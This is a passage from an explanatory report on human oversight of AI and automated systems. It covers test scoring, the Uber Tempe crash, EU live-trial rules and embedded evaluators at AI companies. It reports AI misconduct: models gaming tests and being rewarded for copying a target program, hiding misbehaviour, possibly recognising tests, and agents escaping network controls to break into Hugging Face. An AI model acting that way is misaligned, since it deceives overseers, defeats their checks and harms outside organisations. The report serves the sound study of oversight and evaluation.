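| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
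| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

When a model cheats on a task, none of the three ways to score the attempt is clearly right. Counting it as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding such attempts removes many of the longest tasks, which are the most informative.

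METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and from other test scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion may well be correct, but it rests partly on OpenAI's own results, which an outside evaluation is meant to check.

Agreeing beforehand on how to treat cheating would stop a developer from choosing the most convenient row of the table. But to improve the measurement, testers must close the loophole and run the affected tasks again, under the same controls as any other rerun. The International Network recommends cutting off internet access where a test does not need it, isolating the test environment carefully, and using other models to scan transcripts for cheating. People should check a sample of what the scanners report, since scanners make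 mistakes.

A grader that looks only at the final answer will not detect cheating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a case in OpenAI's training where an agent copied the program it was meant to recreate and received a reward for success. If the grader in a test works the same way, re-grading the final answers will repeat the mistake, so the witness has to read the steps the model took to reach them.

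### When the model knows it is a test

Some models can detect that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Such a model could behave well in the test and differently afterwards. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the test environment.

Evaluators look for evaluation awareness in the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. In 2025, METR used an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. However, a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. The International Network also notes this weakness and says that measuring such unwritten awareness is still an open research problem. It advises evaluators to report any awareness they find alongside the score.

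Making a test look more like ordinary work should help. A developer could mix test tasks into a model's normal workload, like the fictional applicants in the hiring manager's queue. This is easier with routine office tasks than with tests of dangerous abilities, which look unusual even when carefully disguised.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, which METR found reassuring because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. On this reasoning, a model's behaviour in a test, whether good or bad, cannot settle whether it is safe.

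METR says better evidence might come from two of OpenAI's practices. The company monitors how its staff use models internally, and it avoids training models in ways that would teach them to hide their reasoning. An outsider who could examine both would have some grounds for deciding whether a clean result meant that the model was safe or only that it was being careful during the test. METR considers this impossible in an ordinary pre-release test because it requires deep access to internal systems. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, also by METR, proposes that outsiders study a developer's internal incidents as well as its models, which is one reason some evaluators now work inside AI companies.

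### Watching the boundary of the test

A witness who focuses on the test score can miss what the system is doing elsewhere. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, the models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

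Axios reports that on 27 June a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity and that responders traced it to the agents, but the on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. A month earlier, an internal team had seen agents going online without permission. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it could have responded faster to some of the early signs.

The on-call staff were overseers in the full sense, because they had a correct alert and the power to act on it. In signal detection terms, their threshold for stopping the test was too high. This is easier to see in hindsight, since security staff receive many false alarms. But pausing a test for a day does far less harm than a break-in at another company, so a low threshold would have been better.

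It would help to settle the threshold before the run, along with the pass criteria. The plan could require the testers to halt at any unapproved connection to an outside system, and to restart only after someone with no stake in the result has reviewed the connection. The witness would then need to see network and access records as well as transcripts. She should know who can stop the test, and should record what that person decides, but she would not have to stop it herself.

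The investigation that followed also shows why it is useful for outsiders to state what they did not see. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune reports that OpenAI had asked them to cover only the events of 7 to 13 July. The decision not to stop the evaluation was made on 27 June, outside that period, so the public depends mainly on OpenAI's account of it.

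### Tests that come too late

Outsiders usually test a model shortly before its release, when the company already has a launch date in mind, and some get access only after the release. A witness who finds a flaw in the procedure this late can record it, but the developer has little time to design a better test. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum considers reviews of methods most valuable early on.

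Even a thorough test just before release would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI used only internally. It was also running with reduced safeguards. To protect outsiders from such a model, a company has to test both the model and the barriers around it before its own staff start using it.

Test results also go out of date. Drift is one cause, and NIST points out that some AI systems keep learning after a test. Annex VII partly addresses this by requiring providers to tell the notified body about planned changes that could affect compliance. This helps less when the system stays the same but its environment changes. For example, nurses may be using a triage tool that passed its test in summer on patients with a new strain of flu in winter, and they will be the first people in a position to notice a problem.

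## How are live trials supervised, and who answers for failure?

A live trial exposes people to an AI system before anyone knows how well it works outside the laboratory. If a triage tool or a self-driving car fails during the trial, it can injure someone who may not know that a trial is under way, and the overseer may be that person's last protection.

### What the AI Act requires of a live trial

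Article 60 of the EU AI Act lets providers test high-risk systems in real conditions before putting them on the market. It originally covered only the systems listed in Annex III, such as hiring tools, but the 2026 amendments extended it to products such as medical devices. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. A company testing an interview-scoring tool on real applicants therefore already needs competent overseers, while an employer using the finished tool will not need them under Article 26 until December 2027.

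The provider must send the market surveillance authority a testing plan that sets out the trial's aims, methods, participants, duration and monitoring. Unless national law rules out approval by silence, the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, even if no official has read it. The trial can last up to six months, and the provider can extend it by another six.

Four of the other conditions matter most for oversight:

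- **Qualified overseers.** The provider and any deployers taking part must oversee the trial through people who are qualified in the field and have the capacity, training and authority to do the job.
- **Reversible outputs.** It must be possible to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.
- **Consent.** Participants must agree beforehand and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions* reproduces the list of what they must be told, which includes the trial's nature, its objectives and any possible inconvenience. Police trials can go ahead without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but they must not harm the people involved.
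- **Suspension.** After a serious incident, the provider must report it and reduce the risk immediately. If it cannot, it must suspend the trial until it can, or end it.

Reversibility probably protects people most when a system only gives advice. If an interview tool on trial wrongly rejects an applicant, the employer can put her back on the list, provided someone notices before the job is filled.

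National authorities must have the power to demand information, check how a provider conducts a trial, and inspect it without warning, remotely or on site. An inspector who arrives unannounced is more likely to see how overseers normally behave. Under Article 76 of the Act, an authority that learns of a serious incident, or has other grounds to think that a trial breaks the rules, can also order changes to the trial, suspend it or end it. It must give its reasons and explain how the provider can challenge the decision.

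Road trials come under different rules. Under the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, most of the EU AI Act does not apply directly to certain products with their own safety laws, including cars, aircraft and now machinery. The Act's *Article 60a* lets each member state decide whether to allow trials of these products and adopt a framework for them. The framework must include most of Article 60's conditions, but it need not require outputs to be reversible. This exception is realistic because a collision can't be reversed, but it means the overseer of a car has to act before the harm occurs.

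Consent offers little protection on the road either. The Act defines the subject of a trial as someone who "participates" in it, which describes a passenger better than a pedestrian who crosses in front of the car. Article 76 is also not among the provisions that apply to these products, so an authority's power to halt a road trial would have to come from the national framework or from vehicle law.

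### The crash in Tempe

The best-documented failure of a live trial happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road with no crosswalk. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with one safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own data:

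| Seconds before impact | How the system classified Herzberg | What happened in the car |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | It continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | An unknown object or a vehicle, changing several times | It continued at about the same speed |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, not in the car's path | It continued at about the same speed |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The system planned to steer around her |
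| 1.2 | A bicycle, directly in the car's path | The system held back emergency braking for one second |
| 0.2 | A bicycle, directly in the car's path | An alert sounded and the system planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | No change | Vasquez took the wheel at 39 mph |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the system never recognised her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was steadily crossing the road. The software also did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

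Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. The delay was also meant to give the operator time to take over, but no alert sounded when it began. If the system's permitted braking could no longer prevent a crash after the delay, the system would not brake hard even to reduce the impact.

Volvo's emergency braking might have helped, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies feared the radars would interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

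In signal detection terms, Uber set a high threshold for emergency braking to avoid false alarms and relied on the operator to catch what the system missed. This design can be reasonable while a system is still unreliable, but only if the operator is watching the road.

### What the operator was doing

Video from a camera inside the car shows that Vasquez spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put a phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the impact. The last time, she looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it.

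The backup driver's personal phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. But her lawyers later said the show was playing on the passenger seat while she read a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). She had told investigators she was using the car's built-in tablet, which displayed the route and let operators note unusual events, but its records show no such activity.

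The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash. Streetlights lit the road and nothing blocked the view. The agency ruled out fatigue, lack of training and mechanical faults, and found no sign that drugs or alcohol had affected Vasquez.

The investigators described Vasquez's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, monitoring a system too little because it rarely fails. This is closely related to the automation bias that experiments find in radiologists and pilots. She had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. Complacency is a good explanation for drifting attention, but a less convincing one for starting a television show before the trip.

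### What the company was doing

Uber originally put two people in each test car. One sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over, and the other noted anything unusual on a laptop. In September and October 2017 the company gave both jobs to one person, because a new tablet had made note-taking easier and using one operator let it run more cars. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two operators, according to Fortune (2019).

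The tablet made notes quicker to enter, but a lone operator now had to look away from the road to enter them. The NTSB adds that a second person could have spotted hazards and reminded the driver of her duties. The experiments in which pairs did no better than individuals cast some doubt on the first benefit. The second seems more likely here, since few people would watch television at work for 40 minutes beside a colleague whose job was to record problems.

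Uber also had a camera pointed at every operator, but its supervisors rarely looked at the footage, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. The company still caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018, and it retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Uber should have recognized from those cases that phone use was a recurring problem, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's footage before the crash. She had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

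A supervisor could have exposed the problem by checking ten random moments of video from the trip while the car was moving. On average, Vasquez would have been looking down in three or four of them. One downward glance could be innocent, but several would have been a good reason to watch more of the video.

Uber's self-driving division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. Arizona did not make up for this, because it required no application from companies that tested with a person on board. The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing causes Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, Arizona's weak supervision, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

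Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later with many changes:

| | Before the crash | After testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Attention checks | Recordings that supervisors rarely reviewed | A chime after several seconds of looking away, and a report to a supervisor |
| Driving time | Up to 10 hours, with a break after 4.5 | Up to 4 hours per shift, with a break after 2 |
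| Top speed in tests | 45 mph | 25 mph |
| Emergency braking | A one-second delay, with Volvo's system off | No delay, with Volvo's system on |
| Responsibility for safety | The head of operations | A separate safety department |

Any employee could also now ask the company to suspend testing over a safety concern. Uber told investigators that its newer software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact and prevented the crash. Uber based this on its own simulation of a crash it already knew about, which is weaker evidence than a test on new situations. The changes to supervision are more useful to other organisations because they do not depend on the software working correctly.

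### Who answered for the death

Prosecutors first considered whether Uber was criminally liable. The Maricopa County prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the charging decision to neighbouring Yavapai County, according to a letter from the Yavapai County Attorney (2019). The Yavapai office found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but gave no further explanation, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) notes. The office referred Vasquez's conduct back to the police, who had already called the crash "entirely avoidable", according to Insurance Journal (2019).

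Uber quickly reached a settlement with Herzberg's family, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. Vasquez's case took five years. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in September 2020, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, and the offence could become a misdemeanour if she completed the probation.

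The prosecution and defense disagreed about how much Uber's decisions should count. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, and that a crash was only a matter of time (NHPR reports both arguments). Both could be right, because a driver may be able to avoid a crash that the company could have foreseen.

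### A moral crumple zone?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which blame falls on the nearest human, who had little control over what the machine did. The term refers to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) develops the idea from the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

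The Tempe crash fits the idea only partly. Vasquez had a steering wheel, a brake pedal, training, and at least two seconds to act. The question raised in the law journal is whether anyone can reasonably expect a backup driver to respond instantly. That would be a strong defence for a driver who had been watching the road and whose only warning was the alert 0.2 seconds before impact. It is weaker for Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road without waiting for an alert.

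The idea works better as a description of how blame was shared out. People other than Vasquez switched off Volvo's braking, added the one-second delay, removed the second operator and left the camera footage unwatched. Each decision made a lapse more dangerous or harder to detect, and the people responsible faced no charges. Uber had already caught 18 other operators using phones, so replacing Vasquez would have removed one risky operator but left the conditions that made the risk so serious.

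An overseer would fit Elish's description more fully if she had watched carefully but had no real chance of preventing the failure. A triage nurse who has 30 seconds per patient and whose name appears on every decision could easily be in that position. So could a hiring manager whose employer discourages overrides and then blames her for a discriminatory shortlist.

### Does personal responsibility keep overseers alert?

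The opposing view is that overseers pay attention because they will have to answer for mistakes, and that blaming the company instead would invite carelessness. NTSB member Bruce Landsberg stressed in a statement attached to the board's report that Vasquez knew the phone rule. In a bachelor's thesis, *Effective human oversight in Artificial Intelligence*, Jauhiainen (2025) argues that accountability makes oversight more effective by improving people's performance, how they process information and their sense of morality. The thesis reviews other research, so it adds little evidence of its own, but it agrees with the monitoring experiment on individual feedback.

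Prosecution after a death is much more remote than feedback from an employer. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and Vasquez had completed it 73 times without an accident like this one. To Vasquez, the chance that one glance at a phone would lead to a criminal charge must have seemed close to zero. Uber's rules also allowed it to dismiss drivers for using a phone, but that threat was weak because supervisors hardly ever checked.

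A chime is a small penalty, but if it sounds every time an overseer looks away for a few seconds, it probably does more for attention than a severe punishment that almost never happens. However, Uber introduced the chime along with other changes, and nobody measured its effect alone. Harsh liability could also make overseers hide near misses, which a company needs to know about to find out where its system fails. Overseers should still be personally responsible, but mainly for conduct that their employer can observe and correct before anyone is hurt.

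### What rules demand of safety operators

The UK government's *Code of Practice: Automated Vehicle Trialling* (2022) calls for a driver or operator, inside or outside the vehicle, who is "ready, able, and willing" to resume control. Under the code, companies should train these people and record data from the vehicle. The code is guidance, but ordinary driving law still applies to the person responsible for the vehicle.

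Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, once the government has authorised a car as self-driving, the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, and a company has to answer for it instead. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to put the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027. A safety driver in an unauthorised prototype does not get this immunity, even though the car is less reliable, because the driver's job is to catch its mistakes. This makes the employer's support more important.

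California's Vehicle Code requires a test driver to sit in the driver's seat, monitor the car and be able to take over immediately. In 2019, according to the NTSB, the state's permits also required special training, crash reports and a yearly count of how often the automated system disengaged. Critics pointed out that a company could improve its count by leaving the system engaged in riskier situations. A good reporting rule would require companies to report what happened in each disengagement as well as the total.

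When nobody is in the driver's seat, someone else has to be responsible for how the car drives. Since July 2026, California's Assembly Bill 1777 has allowed police to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a car breaks a traffic law while driving itself.

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping in production cars, has the most exact rules on attention. The car must keep checking that the driver is available by detecting at least two signs, such as eye movements or use of the controls, within the previous 30 seconds. When it needs the driver to take over, it must normally allow at least ten seconds before it starts to stop itself, and it must perform an emergency manoeuvre if a collision is imminent. The regulation does not govern prototypes, but it is a useful comparison with Vasquez's case, in which the alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact and the system was designed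 not to brake hard.

Limits on working hours are harder to find in these rules than duties to stay alert. In its July 2018 guidance, which officials said the Tempe crash had influenced, Pennsylvania asked companies for measures against fatigue and inattention. For trials above 25 mph, it also called for either a second operator or enhanced training. Arizona had not changed its rules for trials with a person on board by the time the NTSB reported in November 2019.

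Remote supervision makes constant attention even less realistic. Suppose one person oversees 20 cars and divides her time equally among them. If a pedestrian steps in front of one, the chance that she is watching that car is one in 20, and the image still has to reach her before she can respond. She can help when a car has stopped and its software cannot determine how to proceed, but she cannot be the last safeguard in an emergency that lasts five seconds. The car must be able to brake or stop safely without her, and the company should have to demonstrate this before it removes the operator from the vehicle.

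### When is it fair to hold an overseer responsible?

Sterz and colleagues' conditions of power, knowledge and self-control are a good starting point, but an overseer's employer largely determines whether she can meet them. Before anyone blames an individual, it makes sense to ask what that employer had provided:

| What an overseer needs | What Vasquez had |
|---|---|
| Enough time to respond | Two to four seconds if watching the road, but only 0.2 seconds after the alert |
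| Working controls and the authority to use them | Yes |
| Training in the system's limits | Yes |
| Conditions that help a person stay attentive | Few: no colleague in the car and no alarm for looking away |
| An employer that checks whether people follow the rules | Hardly: supervisors rarely reviewed the footage |
| A reliable record of what happened | Yes: video of the operator and detailed data from the car |

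On this evidence, it was fair to hold Vasquez responsible for watching a phone instead of the road. It was much less fair that nobody else faced a penalty in court, since Uber controlled most of what was missing from the table. Whether Uber committed a crime depends on Arizona law and on evidence that the prosecutor did not discuss.

Under the EU AI Act, the provider is liable for damage caused during a live trial, in line with EU and national liability law. This helps injured people get compensation, but it doesn't settle whether an overseer can also face criminal charges. The Act requires providers and deployers who run a trial together to agree in writing on their roles and responsibilities. They could use that agreement to state who can stop the trial, how long an overseer may work without a break, and who checks that she is paying attention.

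A record of the drive can protect a careful overseer as well as help a prosecutor. Without the video and the car's data, nobody could have told whether Vasquez had ignored a visible pedestrian or had never had a chance to stop. An organisation that keeps no such record should not be able to blame its overseer simply because she was the last person who could have acted.

Employers should also treat the same conduct the same way whether or not it ends in a crash. An operator who looks at a phone for 26 seconds on an empty road is as careless as one who does it while somebody is crossing, and her employer can still correct her before anyone is hurt.

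## How independent are evaluators inside AI companies?

Before the Tempe crash, Arizona did not check how Uber supervised its safety operators, so it could not know that Uber left most of the video unwatched. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the companies, where they can see some supervision practices like these directly. These evaluators reach their own conclusions, and some of what they have published is awkward for the companies. But they are much less independent in other ways, because the company decides what they may look at and can remove evidence from their reports, and they work there under a contract rather than a law.

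### Why evaluators moved inside

Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), argues that testing a finished model just before its release is too late for the most serious risks. A model that works against its developers could do harm while only employees are using it, for instance by corrupting the training of its successor. The risk also depends heavily on the company, including whether it monitors every internal use of the model and how staff respond to alarms. An outsider cannot learn this by questioning the model. Apollo Research adds that models may recognise when they are being tested.

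The first two arguments are strong. Evaluation awareness is a weaker reason for evaluators to work inside a company, because a model can also detect tests run by insiders. But insiders may at least be able to read records of how the model behaves in ordinary work.

The companies made their promises in September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face attack became public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". They would verify that it kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both training and finished models. Sam Altman of OpenAI then pledged the same, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

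Evaluators had much weaker rights a year earlier. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts at the time. Evaluators needed OpenAI's written approval to publish their work, and anything they learned from an unreleased model counted as confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy. But a company with the power to approve a report can block it for any reason, and readers may never find out that it existed.

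### What the agreements allow

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

| Agreement | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic with METR | Six people assess risks from Anthropic's models and practices | "Employee-like", with internal tools, company equipment and workspace | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions |
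| OpenAI with Apollo Research | Six people spend four months looking for attempts by models to subvert their developers' control | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records; approved staff | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| OpenAI with METR | Two planned assessments, one of misbehaviour in a large training run and one of OpenAI's monitors | For the first, versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Independent, subject to redaction and requests for delay |
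| OpenAI with Transluce | A six-week review of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents | One report, subject to redaction, with no results on models used only internally |
| OpenAI with Goodfire | Researchers help monitor and debug training | Model internals | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some made public |

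Goodfire's role is the least like an independent check. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. That seems right, because OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for the findings and will use them to improve their models. The Frontier Model Forum would call this supplementation. It could make OpenAI's models safer without giving the public any reason to trust OpenAI more.

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access to models and free tokens, the units in which they sell model use. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a similar arrangement for Transluce, in which OpenAI pays for computing, devices and a temporary workspace but does not pay Transluce or its staff. Neither organisation depends on fees from the firms it inspects, as the Gujarat auditors did, so pay is not the main obstacle to their independence.

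Staff selection gives the company more influence. Transluce can send only people OpenAI approves, and OpenAI can screen them for security or confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. Any company with valuable secrets would want this power, but OpenAI could also use it to keep out a well-known critic. It would help if OpenAI had to give a reason for each refusal and Transluce could publish that reason.

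If an OpenAI employee whom the company has not approved in advance approaches Apollo Research's evaluators, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or the evaluators establish it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can report the refusal.

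Requiring confirmation has some value because an employee can be mistaken. The rule on first contact is harder to defend, because a junior engineer who thinks her manager is ignoring an alarm will probably not tell an evaluator if the evaluator must then involve the company. Like a co-pilot who has to correct the captain, she would be challenging someone who outranks her.

Transluce takes disputes first to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also take a concern directly to the committee, which will receive the full, unredacted report. The committee is separate from the management team, but it belongs to the foundation behind OpenAI, so it is not an outside arbiter.

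The most useful term may be that evaluators can report publicly when a company refuses them access. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI can refuse, but Transluce will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo Research, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), likewise calls it essential that it can explain the conditions and limits of its work.

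The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most damaging restriction. Evaluators began working inside AI companies largely because models can be dangerous before release, and OpenAI used the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in only internally. Transluce will have access to at least one such internal model. If it found similar behavior, it could tell the board committee but could not publish the result. The ban resembles OpenAI's 2025 contracts, which treated the output of unreleased models as confidential.

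### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was the first big test of the new arrangements. It was a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build better models might advance faster than its own precautions, or anyone else's, can keep up.

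METR's team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, and the study took roughly 28 person-weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, including scores for unreleased models and Anthropic's forecasts for a future one.

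METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success, at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR called the estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised by either 1.3 times or 3 times the old rate.

The main published evidence is an index that combines many test scores. On Anthropic's version of the index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that this gap may exist because earlier scores for Anthropic's models were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. METR also guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration,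 perhaps 80%, but called this substantially uncertain.

Access to unreleased models made a real difference to the result. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, someone could argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change in pace. The internal scores make that argument much harder to defend.

METR could also compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just under two, and that Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that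 "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The distinction matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. The timing doesn't prove that METR's work prompted the statement, but outsiders who had read only the public report could not have made METR's comparison.

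### What readers must take on trust

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about risk, explaining that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

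Anthropic's reason is plausible. A detailed account of what speeds up AI research would be useful to rivals, and helping them go faster could add to the risk that METR was studying. But METR says that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so deeper access lets the company remove more of the eventual report. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's promise to Apollo Research not to ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. The promise is useful but would be hard to enforce, because an unfavourable finding about an internal system will usually be confidential as well.

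METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop research from accelerating further, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore cannot judge how carefully METR considered possibilities such as a shortage of computing power, which could cancel out much of the benefit of faster AI researchers.

They must also rely on METR's judgment as well as its honesty. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together. Two honest evaluators could therefore disagree about the same secret data, whereas anyone with access to a figure such as the number of employees would read it the same way.

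Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had set a higher standard six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026). She accepts that outside scientists have to trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they should not also have to trust evaluators' judgment on hard scientific questions. She therefore wants evaluators to publish as much evidence as possible, so that other scientists can tell a good evaluator from a friendly one. The November assessment falls well short of that standard, although the fault is largely not METR's.

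Cotra also doubts that "verification" is the right word for what evaluators can currently do. She argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute, so outsiders are more useful when they form their own hypotheses and gather evidence. METR's study fits this description because it produced an estimate that Anthropic had not published.

### The case against embedded evaluators

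The harshest critic is the newsletter writer SE Gyges, whose *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) argues that METR is not, even if everyone there is honest. The article appeared in September, before the details of the arrangement and METR's assessment came out, so it criticizes the arrangement's design rather than its results.

One objection is that METR and Anthropic are too close socially. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit.

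METR's funding is also less separate from AI companies than it looks. Gyges estimates that METR's free tokens could be worth millions of dollars. Gyges also traces $10 million of its funding to a programme at the RAND Corporation, which had received money from Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the parties always meant the money for METR but admits having no proof. A month before the article appeared, METR had announced around $71 million in commitments, raised over six months. A larger budget makes METR less dependent on any single donor, but this helps less if several donors have a stake in the same company.

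Transluce's funding shows how difficult it is for evaluators to find money unconnected to AI companies. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all in unconditional donations. Transluce is now assessing OpenAI, so if its donors influenced it, the larger share from a competitor's employees might make it too hard on its host. Transluce bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems, and it holds no shares in AI companies itself. These rules address the staff's personal interests better than the organisation's need to raise money next year.

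Gyges also objects to METR's size. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Six evaluators cannot watch everything there, but they do not need to if they can choose where to look, just as a witness can check an automatic grader with a random sample of transcripts. The danger is that the company chooses the sample for them. In its first assessment at OpenAI, METR will set its own priorities, but only within a single training run and the access that the two sides have agreed on.

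The hardest objection to answer comes from Gyges, who argues that Anthropic can simply remove METR if it causes trouble. None of the agreements lets an evaluator halt a training run or delay a release, so in the terms used for overseers, evaluators can monitor but not intervene. They can publish their findings, or leave and explain why, but either works only if someone else cares enough to act.

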